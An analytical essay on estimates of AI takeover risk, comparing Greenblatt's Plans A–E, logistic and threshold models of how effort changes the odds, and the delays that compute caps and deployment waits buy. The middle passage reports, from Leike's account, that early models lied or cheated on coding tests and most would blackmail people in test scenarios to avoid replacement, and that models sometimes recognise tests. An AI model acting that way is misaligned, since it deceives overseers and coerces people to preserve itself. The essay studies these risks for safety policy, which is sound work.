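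Some people do not think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who is one of them, described an "epistemic chasm" between the two sides in a reply to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In the survival-stories calculation, Lee's view means a much higher chance of a technical plateau, because Cappelen and colleagues define extremely powerful AI as AI capable of threatening humanity's survival. Raising that chance from 10 to 90 percent would cut the alignment fan's risk to 2.4 percent. Cappelen and colleagues answer that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability, running much of the economy and many weapons, could be dangerous without any of them being superintelligent. This seems right, but it depends on people handing over that much control.

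The bigger limitation here is that the estimates cover a few thousand years. Much of the philosophers' pessimism about oversight rests on small risks adding up over that time. If the alignment fan's 21.6 percent were spread evenly over 2,000 years, only about 0.1 percent would fall in any one decade. Cappelen and colleagues say their challenges also apply to shorter periods, but they do not give separate numbers. Their definition is also narrower than the one used here, because it excludes futures in which AI systems hold political control but allow people much freedom in their personal lives.

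### Estimates that vary with effort

One person's estimates for several levels of effort are more useful than a single probability for judging how much of the risk people could remove, because a single probability, however careful, doesn't measure how the risk changes with effort.

The AI Futures Project's estimate falls from 75 to about 40 percent on the assumption that independent assessors with employee-level access judge how much risk each company is running, and that the government holds the companies to a limit while the United States stays ahead of China. The project translates this into a risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. It concedes that this is "enormously high" compared with the limit for aircraft, which American regulators set at a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

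The monthly figure is only roughly consistent with the total. Three companies at 1 percent a month each for 18 months produce a cumulative hazard of 0.54 and a risk of about 42 percent, close to the stated 40 percent. But the regulation is supposed to slow takeoff. If it added a year, the same monthly rate would produce a risk of about 59 percent, and the limit would have to be nearer 0.6 percent a month per company to bring the risk back to 40 percent. The discrepancy matters little for an example, but it is a reason not to treat the numbers as precise. Gan describes them as the project's judgments rather than estimated parameters.

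*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a more detailed comparison. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes five levels of political will, from a strong international agreement to almost no dedicated effort. Each level gives safety researchers a different amount of extra time before AI becomes too dangerous. Charbel Raphael, who criticizes parts of the framework, lists Greenblatt's estimates of how likely each plan is and how likely an AI takeover would be under it.

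| Plan | What happens | Time for safety work | Chance of the plan | Takeover risk under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely on a slow, controlled takeoff | About 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside the company works with limited computing power | Little or none | 45% | 45% |
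| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None | 15% | 75% |

Weighting each risk by the chance of its plan gives an overall takeover risk of about 38 percent.

Moving from Plan E to Plan D removes 30 percentage points of risk and moving from D to C removes another 25, whereas C to B removes 7 and B to A only 6. So if Greenblatt is right, relatively modest effort inside companies, with at most nine months of extra time, removes 55 of the 68 points that separate the worst plan from the best. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would lower the overall risk by 2.5 points, but shifting the same amount from B to A would lower it by only 0.6. Greenblatt therefore wants most effort to go into improving Plans C and D.

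One reason to believe the large early gains is that companies have left a good deal undone. Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, used to think that solving misalignment would take brilliant new insights. He now thinks that around 40 known measures, none of which seems that hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will find time for. *The current bottleneck is political will*, which quotes him, argues that every increment of effort between Plan D and Plan A is worthwhile. Its author runs a think tank that lobbies for such measures and says that readers should discount the argument accordingly.

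The gaps reflect more than the effect of extra time. Plan C also needs a company whose leaders are willing to use their lead for safety, and such leaders would presumably do many other things better too. If time alone explained the difference between Plans D and C, each month of a two-to-nine-month lead would remove roughly 3 to 12 percentage points of risk. A company that delayed a training run by a month and changed nothing else would not get that benefit.

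The risk under a plan is also different from the effect of adopting it. Governments might agree to Plan A only after an unmistakable warning, which would itself make people more careful. Or they might agree because alignment had turned out to be especially hard, which would make the plan look less effective than it was. The table also gives no estimates for levels of effort between two plans. Half the effort needed to get from D to C might achieve half of the 25-point reduction, most of it, or hardly any if the benefit depends on finishing some crucial piece of work.

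*The current bottleneck is political will* reports Greenblatt's newer estimates for *AI 2040*, which still put the risk under Plan D at about 45 percent but raise the risk under Plan A from 7 percent to about 19. The gap between the plans has shrunk from 38 points to 26. The older Plan A figure seems to have depended on a nearly ideal version of the plan. Kokotajlo, who worked on the same scenario, gives a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and the scenario's authors give something like the plan only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. The similar risk figures for Plan A only weakly corroborate each other, because these people work together and share many assumptions.

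Even the order of the middle plans is open to dispute. Charbel Raphael doubts that the United States could spend one to three years on safety under Plan B while China kept racing. When he asked an AI model for a rough second opinion, it raised the estimated risk under that plan from 13 to about 27 percent. The higher figure deserves little weight, but it is above Greenblatt's 20 percent for the less ambitious Plan C. Charbel Raphael thinks the same problem would also raise the risk under Plans C and D.

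Greenblatt has a strong forecasting record. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest. That is a decent reason to take his views on AI capabilities seriously, but forecasts for a single year cannot show whether he is right about the odds of takeover under a plan nobody has tried.

Nate Soares doubts that even Plan A would work as written, because he expects people working on alignment with the help of AI to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the best hope is that the attempt would persuade world leaders to shut development down. Somebody with his view might fill in the table with almost the same very high risk for Plans B, C and D. The uneven gaps between Greenblatt's estimates follow from his belief that a few months of ordinary safety work would accomplish a lot, so they are not evidence for that belief.

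## How extra effort translates into better odds

In Greenblatt's estimates, the first steps up from Plan E remove far more risk than the last steps towards Plan A. This is partly arithmetic, because the same proportional improvement in the odds adds fewer percentage points once success is likely. Greenblatt gives humanity a 25 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan E and 55 percent under Plan D, so the odds of success improve 3.7-fold. They improve 3.3-fold from D to C, 1.7-fold from C to B and twofold from B to A. The step from B to A therefore improves the odds more than the step from C to B, but removes slightly less risk.

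### The S-shaped curve

People usually describe this effect with a logistic curve, which plots the chance of success against effort. Suppose each extra unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The log odds, L, then rise in a straight line, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

This curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent but about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent. The same small amount of extra effort therefore adds about 25 times as much probability at 50 percent as it does at 1 or 99 percent.

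A step that doubles the odds changes the chance of success from p to 2p/(1 + p):

| Chance of success before | After the odds double | Gain in percentage points | Share of the remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 | 9% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 33% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 47% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 50% |

Doubling the odds of avoiding catastrophe adds little to the probability of avoiding it when that probability starts at 99 percent or 1 percent. But it halves the remaining danger when starting from 99 percent, and leaves almost all of the danger in place when starting from 1 percent.

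Nobody has observed this curve for AI, since history happens only once, and the constant factor is an assumption. A rough S-shape is still a reasonable guess, because someone who doesn't know how hard the problem is will usually consider a middling difficulty most likely. As effort increases, the chance of having done enough will then rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

### Near the bottom or in the middle

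Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks humanity is near the bottom of the curve. He set out the underlying idea in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company that wants drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The man in charge has no intuition for how someone might trick the drones into handing over money. An investor argues that raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable. The security expert replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. Tactful advice might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, which still rounds to a 0.0 percent chance. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15 percent chance to 47 percent.

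The expert is pessimistic because the company lacks a founder or trusted co-founder with a rare talent for security. In the expert's view, neither a little extra work nor an outside adviser with limited authority could make up for this. Even a well-led project would need at least two more years or 50 percent more development time, whichever was less. Yudkowsky suggests that the lesson applies to any new, complex system that has to stay reliable under strong pressure to find its weaknesses, and he considers AI alignment even harder than computer security.

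By 2022 Yudkowsky thought that humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. To keep people motivated, he proposed valuing their work by how much it added to the log odds of survival, with each doubling of the odds counting as one bit. Starting from a chance of one in a million, twenty doublings would raise the chance to about 50 percent, but the first sixteen would raise it only to 6 percent. Counting bits gives credit to the early projects, without which the later doublings would add very little to the chance of survival. But Yudkowsky expected people to find only a handful of bits, and expected bad news to cancel them.

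Log odds work well as a measure of progress but can mislead people who are choosing between gambles. Suppose a policy is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance of survival. The overall chance is 0.55 percent, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5 percent. But the average of the log odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.32 percent, so somebody maximising log odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5 percent. One defence of maximising log odds is that it makes sense when there will be many later opportunities to multiply the odds, much as a gambler with many bets to come should not stake everything on one. For a single final decision, the plain probability is the right thing to maximise.

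Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Yudkowsky's placement in 2023. He thought humanity had a better than 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. In his view, training might happen to produce systems of roughly human ability that do what their supervisors intend. Fairly ordinary measures could also help, such as intensive adversarial testing and AI "watchdogs" trained to find dangers in other AIs. He compared imperfect protection to a mosquito net full of holes, which may still prevent malaria. Well-behaved systems might then greatly outnumber misaligned ones and take on much of the remaining safety research. Karnofsky found the main objections plausible, but thought each was less than 50 percent likely to be right. He concluded that events could still go many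 different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable in such situations.

This is a decent argument against near-certain doom, but weaker evidence that a small step would achieve much. Someone who cannot decide between the two men might give equal weight to a world where the chance of success is 0.1 percent and one where it is 50 percent, for an overall chance of about 25 percent. Doubling the odds in both worlds raises that to 33 percent, whereas a 25 percent chance on a single curve would rise to 40 percent. In the extreme case, someone torn between certain doom and certain safety would put the chance at 50 percent and still expect extra effort to change nothing. A middling estimate is therefore weaker support for modest steps when it comes from not knowing which world we are in.

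### Evidence about our position

More useful evidence would be how much effort it takes to fix a known fault and whether the fix still works on stronger models. If small fixes keep working, the chance of success is probably well above the bottom of the curve, but it could be much lower if researchers work hard on a problem and make no progress.

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), by a leader of Anthropic's alignment research, reports that several of the first models to undergo heavy reinforcement learning lied or cheated on coding tests, and that most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added some training examples and prompts aimed at the blackmail, along with data for the system that scores a model's answers. Blackmail fell to essentially zero in the company's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. This is a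 large improvement for a small effort, although models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Leike thinks such recognition explains only a small part of the broader improvement in alignment that Anthropic measured.

He also warns that researchers were still working "on easy mode", since people could read and understand what the models did. His team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise hard tasks that have no clear right answer, but made little progress. Supervising those tasks is closer to the problem of supervising AI that people can no longer follow.

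Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, estimated in early 2024 the risk of catastrophe from three routes to misalignment. He put it at 5 to 10 percent from pretraining alone, 10 to 15 percent from later training bringing out a misaligned character, and 20 to 25 percent from training on long tasks that reward a model for gathering resources and power. By November 2025, according to his *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he had cut the pretraining figure, already the smallest of the three, to 1 to 5 percent. But he thought developers had met only an easy version of the misaligned-character problem and had barely begun the long-task training that worried him most.

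Both accounts are now about a year old, and models have improved quickly since. The Hugging Face attack showed that serious misalignment could persist at a leading company, but also that some fixes that required little effort were still available.

Other researchers have become much more optimistic. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Such optimism also lowers the expected value of extra effort. Doubling the odds of success cuts a 45 percent risk by about 16 percentage points, but a 6.5 percent risk by only about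 3. Greenblatt, by contrast, considers the risk "very elastic to how much people try", as someone whose estimate is near the middle of the curve would expect.

### When the required effort is an unknown threshold

Some safety work may be worthless until it is finished. Half of a method for controlling superintelligence, for instance, might not control it at all. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) models the extreme case, in which a problem remains entirely unsolved until total effort reaches the threshold D needed to solve it.

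It may seem that a small step is nearly always wasted on such a problem. It is, but since nobody knows D in advance, any given step has some chance of being the one that crosses the threshold. Let z₀ be the effort people will make anyway, and z₁ the total after adding a little more. The addition changes the outcome only if the threshold lies between them:

Gain in the chance of success = P(z₀ < D ≤ z₁)

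To put a number on this, suppose the lowest plausible threshold is x, the highest is y, and every doubling of effort in between is equally likely to contain D. Cotton-Barratt calls this assumption log-uniform. The chance that a total effort of z will be enough is then log(z/x) / log(y/x). Subtracting the chance at z₀ from the chance at z₁ gives

Gain = log(z₁/z₀) / log(y/x)

If y is k doublings above x, the denominator is k × log 2. Doubling the effort makes the numerator log 2, so the gain is 1/k. If y is ten doublings above x, or roughly a thousand times as large, doubling the effort adds 10 percentage points and increasing it by 10 percent adds about 1.4 points.

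Small steps therefore still have value when the threshold is sharp, but most of them will turn out to have made no difference, and each is worth less when the range of possible difficulties is wider. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns against forgetting this range. Suppose the best guess for D is 1,100 units of effort and the world is on course to supply 1,000. An extra 200 units would be decisive if that guess were right, but if D could lie anywhere across ten doublings, they would add only 2.6 percentage points to the chance of success. The essay recommends "moderate fatalism", meaning that people should expect their own work not to be decisive but may still find the small chance worth taking.

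Cotton-Barratt suggests a rough sign that we are deeply ignorant of a problem's difficulty, which is that no tenfold range of difficulty has more than a 30 percent chance of containing the threshold for success. If the probability is spread evenly over each doubling of difficulty, the full range must span at least eleven doublings, so doubling the effort would add at most about 9 percentage points to the chance of success.

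The value of a small step doesn't depend heavily on how wide the range is. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that people have some chance of solving by the time total effort reaches a given multiple of today's. Suppose that chance is 50 percent. If the multiple is ten, increasing effort by 10 percent now adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of solving the problem. If the multiple is a thousand, it adds about 0.7. Making the problem a hundred times harder reduces the value of the step only by a factor of three. The value can fall to nearly nothing, however, if the problem is impossible or if any solution is plainly far beyond present effort.

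The model also fails when people know that some minimum effort is necessary. If stopping a well-funded thief from copying an AI system's weights took a known amount of security work, doing half of that work might provide hardly any protection against that thief.

Failure so far can raise the value of the next doubling of effort. If people have worked through three of the ten doublings without success, the threshold must lie in the remaining seven, so the next has a one in seven chance of reaching it. But this assumes that they would have recognised success. A company with a well-behaved model may not know whether it has solved alignment or only failed to find the fault, so it may not be able to revise the odds this way.

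### From the steam engine to Apollo

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a widely used scale of how hard AI safety might be, which runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". P vs. NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check, and mathematicians had been working on it for about half a century by then. Hubinger thinks that training away easily detected faults would be enough in a steam-engine world. He thinks an Apollo-sized problem is quite possible and sees little evidence against it.

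*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) attaches rough numbers to the scale, most of them produced by AI models:

| Field | Estimated person-years | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| Apollo | 3.3 to 3.7 million | The programme and the rocketry that led to it |
| P vs. NP | 3,000 to 6,000 | Work up to 2026 |
| AI safety | 3,600 to 27,000 | Work up to 2026 |

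With these figures, the threshold formula can roughly estimate the value of more AI safety research. If about 10,000 person-years have been done so far, which is the middle estimate, and the total required lies between that and Apollo's 3.5 million, the range covers about 8.5 doublings. Doubling all past work would then add 12 percentage points to the chance of success, and another 1,000 person-years would add 1.6. If there were also a one in three chance that the problem was harder than Apollo, and that extra person-years would then achieve next to nothing, the gains would fall to about 8 points and 1.1 points.

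These numbers rely on the assumption that person-years are what matters. Olah places P vs. NP far higher on the scale than steam engines, despite its smaller person-year estimate, because it needs an insight that very few people are equipped to look for. Hiring thousands of engineers would not necessarily bring that insight closer. If alignment is like this, only a small part of today's safety work helps reach the threshold.

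*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* considers that unlikely, because safety in most fields comes from adding precautions and patching holes. It guesses that the work is 10 to 20 percent done. If this is a share of the total effort, doubling the cumulative work two or three more times would complete it. The essay still expects the work to be late, and proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate.

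The difficulty of a problem depends on both the total amount of work and whether people can learn from accidents. Steam engineers could study a burst boiler and build a better one. A much smaller problem would still be dangerous if people had to solve it before the first serious accident.

### Plans with many conditions and plans with several routes

The value of a small improvement also depends on how the parts of a plan fit together. Suppose a plan needs eight independent things to go right, and each has an 80 percent chance. The whole plan then has a 17 percent chance of success:

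0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168

Raising the probability of one of the eight conditions from 80 to 90 percent increases the chance that all eight hold by only 2 percentage points, to 19 percent, because the improvement makes no difference if any of the other seven fails.

Now suppose there are three independent ways to succeed, each with only a 20 percent chance, and any one of them is enough. The plan fails only if all three fail, so its chance of success is

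1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

Raising the chance that one of the three ways works from 20 to 30 percent raises the total chance of success from 49 to 55 percent. That is three times the gain from the same 10-point improvement in the eight-condition plan. The extra effort can change the outcome whenever the other two ways fail, which happens 64 percent of the time.

This advantage depends on each way being uncertain to work. If two of the three were already nearly certain to work, improving the third would hardly matter. A plan that requires many conditions can also benefit greatly if they all improve together. Raising the odds of all eight conditions from 80 to 90 percent raises the plan's overall chance of success from 17 to 43 percent, considerably more than eight times the gain from improving one. A modest increase in care across all the conditions could therefore help a good deal even where a single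 extra safeguard would not.

Leike's plan for superintelligence is to build an AI that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they trust to do it, then have it work out how to align its more powerful successors. This can work only if the first AI is trustworthy, people can judge its work, and there is enough time for it to finish. Hubinger supports the approach, but points out that making the AI researcher trustworthy might itself require solving some of the hard problems, and that a race might leave too little time.

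Some of these conditions can have backups. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes giving top priority to safeguards that let a company correct course after building a misaligned model, which it compares to the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. If a first attempt had a 50 percent chance of producing an aligned model, and the company had a 60 percent chance of catching and fixing a misaligned one, the total chance of success would be 80 percent. Raising the chance of catching and fixing a misaligned model to 70 percent would raise the total to 85 percent.

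Backups are much less useful when they fail for the same reason. A reader's comment on Leike's essay raises this problem for automated research. Human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, but copies of one AI model, or closely related models, would tend to share blind spots. In the three-way plan, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that none of the approaches can work, and that otherwise each has an independent 40 percent chance of success. Each approach still works 20 percent of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 49 to 39 percent. Raising one approach's overall chance from 20 to 30 percent now adds 3.6 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when all three were independent.

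## How much delay modest restraint buys

Starting a training run six weeks late delays dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Anthropic has put off pretraining, but its other research continues, so in January it can begin the run with better methods and more computing power than it would have had in November. The finished model should be better than one started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time. The company mainly loses the help its researchers would have had from the earlier model in the meantime, and its existing models can provide much of that help. Lifland's median estimate of the delay is two or three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

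Even a company that stopped all work for six weeks would fall only about six weeks behind, and any new computing power that arrived during the pause would help it catch up. A rule that stays in force can cause a delay longer than its stated length, because it slows research a little every day and the lost time adds up.

### How the takeoff model works

Lifland's figures come from the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, which estimates how quickly AI would improve if it did more and more of AI research. The main inputs are computing power, human labour and a trend in what METR calls time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of coding task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

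*AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. In the first, AIs take over coding, and the stage ends when they reach the Automated Coder milestone. In the second, their research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, and they can then fully automate AI research. In the third, they improve themselves without human help, passing the top-expert-dominating AI milestone on the way to superintelligence.

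Better AIs can do the research that produces still better ones, but this feedback loop is hindered because good ideas get harder to find and experiments need computing power that coding can't replace. If the AIs' research taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing scarcity of ideas, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Otherwise the acceleration fades.

A stripped-down version in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows the loop in two equations:

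S′/S = R / S^β

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

S is software efficiency, the capability a company gets from each unit of computing power, and S′/S is its growth rate. R is the amount of research, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks AI can do. The exponents α and ζ describe how much labour and computing power contribute, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When AI can do half the tasks, people concentrate on the other half, and their labour counts double. At 90 percent, it counts tenfold. More research raises S, which raises f, which in turn produces more research.

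This version leaves out research taste, so METR does not use it to predict takeoff, but it shows which variable each kind of restraint affects. Delaying a training run postpones one rise in f. A waiting period keeps f at the level of a slightly older model for as long as the rule lasts, and a cap on research computing lowers C.

The full model projects AI capability over time and gives a date for each milestone. The AI Futures Project runs it many times with different parameter values and can compare the dates with and without a policy. The dates for top-expert-dominating AI are less reliable than those for full automation of AI research, because the model converts skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly.

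### Days, weeks and months

Lifland's delays in the table are medians from wide distributions. Gould and Bostock ran the same model separately and measured the delay to superintelligence.

| Restraint | Milestone | Modelled delay | Who ran the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
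| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

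The two sets of figures are consistent, but they come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. A 14-day wait delays the first milestone by about 14 days, the second by about 28 days, and superintelligence by longer still.

A short wait before using each new model has a compounding effect. Suppose the speed of AI research doubles every 120 days when researchers always use the newest model. If they wait 14 days before using each one, their research goes about 7 percent more slowly. Each doubling then takes 129 days, and progress that would have taken a year takes four weeks longer. A 60-day wait stretches each doubling to about 156 days and makes the same progress take about 16 weeks longer. These rough estimates leave out human labour and computing power, but they are close to the full model's results.

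The same arithmetic shows why the benefit depends on the speed of takeoff. If research speed doubled only once a year, a two-week-old model would be almost as good as the newest one, and the 14-day wait would delay a year's progress by less than 10 days. Longer waits also add somewhat less delay per day of waiting. Gould and Bostock's 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as the 14-day one but causes only 3.4 times the delay, because a wait that slows progress also narrows the gap between old and new models.

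Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that once recursive self-improvement takes off, AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate. The delay would be that long only if all progress stopped during each wait, but in practice researchers would keep working with the previous model.

The modelled delays also depend on what the rule covers. Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Anthropic's commitment applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", and Amodei's proposed law would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If a company could improve its research model in many small steps without triggering a wait, the real delay would be shorter than the delays in the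 table.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, tries to close this gap by applying the wait to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training. The company would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's exact weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults, such as those that appear only in large groups of agents or over long tasks, take longer to find. A whole family of models would come under the rule once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. Training could continue in the meantime, because blocking it would give companies a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

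In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock point out that his current proposals would fall well short, and 126 days is only about a third of a year. But his proposed law would let a government agency extend the waiting period well beyond 90 days.

### Stronger limits

Limiting how companies use computing power would cause a longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and shift much of that computing power away from research that makes AI more capable. Their example company spends 64 percent of its computing power on such capability research, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on research with little effect on capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting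 in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think even this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to reach a more lasting agreement.

A tenfold cut does not make takeoff ten times slower. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* puts the median slowdown at about sixfold, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 3.5-fold and 8-fold. To see where this comes from, let k be the factor by which a company cuts its computing power, and suppose that research effort then falls by a factor of k^ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The company can partly make up for smaller training runs with better software, but finding better software gets harder at the rate β. Once progress has settled into its new rhythm, takeoff is slower by a factor of

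N = k^((ε + β) / (1 + β))

If ideas barely get harder to find, β is near zero, and cutting research computing by a factor of k slows takeoff only by a factor of k^ε. If ideas get much harder to find, the slowdown approaches k. A sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut implies an exponent of about 0.78. At that exponent, halving research computing would slow takeoff 1.7-fold, and cutting it from 64 to 15 percent would slow takeoff about threefold. A six-month intelligence explosion would then take 18 months, and the added year is consistent with Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year.

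The same analysis found a flaw in how the standard takeoff model handles training. The model multiplies all the training a company has ever done by its current software efficiency, as if new algorithms retroactively improved old training runs. Capability in the model therefore keeps growing even when training stops. This would make a training pause look less effective than it is, which may be one reason Lifland thinks two or three days slightly understates the effect of Anthropic's delay.

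The effect of a compute cap depends on how much computing power new ideas need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress dramatically. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled each year, so a cap could matter more over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more favourable to caps, because in its model halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. That result assumes that software alone cannot drive a takeoff, but most supporters of caps worry that it could.

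The AI Futures Project suggested a stricter version in the summer. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their computing power on customers and 25 percent on safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. The project assumed that the safety research would accidentally advance capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent to them would. Publication is meant to discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety work, because competitors would share the benefits of research the company had paid for.

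Gan (2026) shows in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety work delays new capabilities only if the extra computing power comes from capability research rather than from customers. The company in Larsen and Dean's example could raise safety research from 4 to 20 percent of its computing power without cutting capability research, although its customers would lose most of their service.

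The AI Futures Project's other main option limits which models may do AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Using a nine-month-old model is a small handicap while AI is improving slowly but a severe one when it is improving fast. Compared with the compute minimums, the rule would therefore allow faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. It would also delay the point at which AIs could sabotage research or shape their successors, and the public would probably see new models before their developer used them for research.

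Caps on AI R&D compute take effect immediately, but most of the delay they provide comes early, when AI is less capable. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps as similar to deployment lags or slightly better. It recommends ideally combining them, to get the immediate slowdown from caps and the long-term benefits of lags, but considers the difference small enough to push for whichever is more feasible.

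In theory, a cap on monthly risk best suits the late, dangerous part of takeoff. A company could move quickly while assessors judged its models safe and would have to slow down as the danger grew. It could also meet the limit by removing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, without slowing down overall. In the summer, the AI Futures Project considered this the ideal system if governments could run it well. By November it argued that pacing based on such safety assessments was not the right approach for the moment, and Lifland now disagrees with Amodei about relying on this kind of pacing. Assessors can verify a computing share fairly objectively, but they would have to estimate the risk of catastrophe under heavy pressure from the companies, with no established way to check their estimates.

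### What companies held back in 2026

The restraint companies actually exercised in 2026 was much smaller. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning on August 18. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. The September pause was broader than Anthropic's later delay because it covered evaluation and all forms of training. Still, an 11-day pause could delay dangerous capabilities by only about 11 days, and by less if staff kept planning experiments or working with weaker models.

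The changes OpenAI made around the first pauses may matter more than the days of delay, because they make a later pause quicker and easier to start. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November, frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company had also begun to require a review before a model moved from research to use by staff.

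Anthropic's pretraining delay is longer but narrower. Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. That delays public access, but Anthropic's own researchers can still use the models after the 14-day wait. Lifland thinks the waiting period matters more than the pretraining delay, provided Anthropic keeps it up throughout takeoff, and values it partly as practice for longer waits.

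Investors do not seem to have expected these steps to cost Anthropic much. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's rise is weak evidence, since it may also reflect hopes for favourable regulation, but it is consistent with delays of days or weeks.

### Compute overhang

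Some critics worry that restraint now will lead to a faster jump in AI capabilities later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes an overhang as a situation in which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computing power for training. A restriction leads to unusually rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or companies find a way around it, and if progress can then catch up to where it would have been.

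Little unused computing power builds up during a short delay. METR's simpler model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year in the near term. At that rate, it would grow about 12 percent in six weeks and nearly 18-fold in three years. Ending a three-year halt overnight could therefore cause a much larger jump than Anthropic will see in January. The AI Futures Project calls such unused capacity "dry tinder" and worries about it more with international agreements, which can last for years, than with domestic rules.

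Strict compute caps could create an overhang even if no chips sat idle. If a government suddenly lifted a 15 percent cap, a company could move computing power from serving customers back to research and more than quadruple its research capacity within days. Lifting the cap gradually would avoid most of this jump, if the government still controlled the timing.

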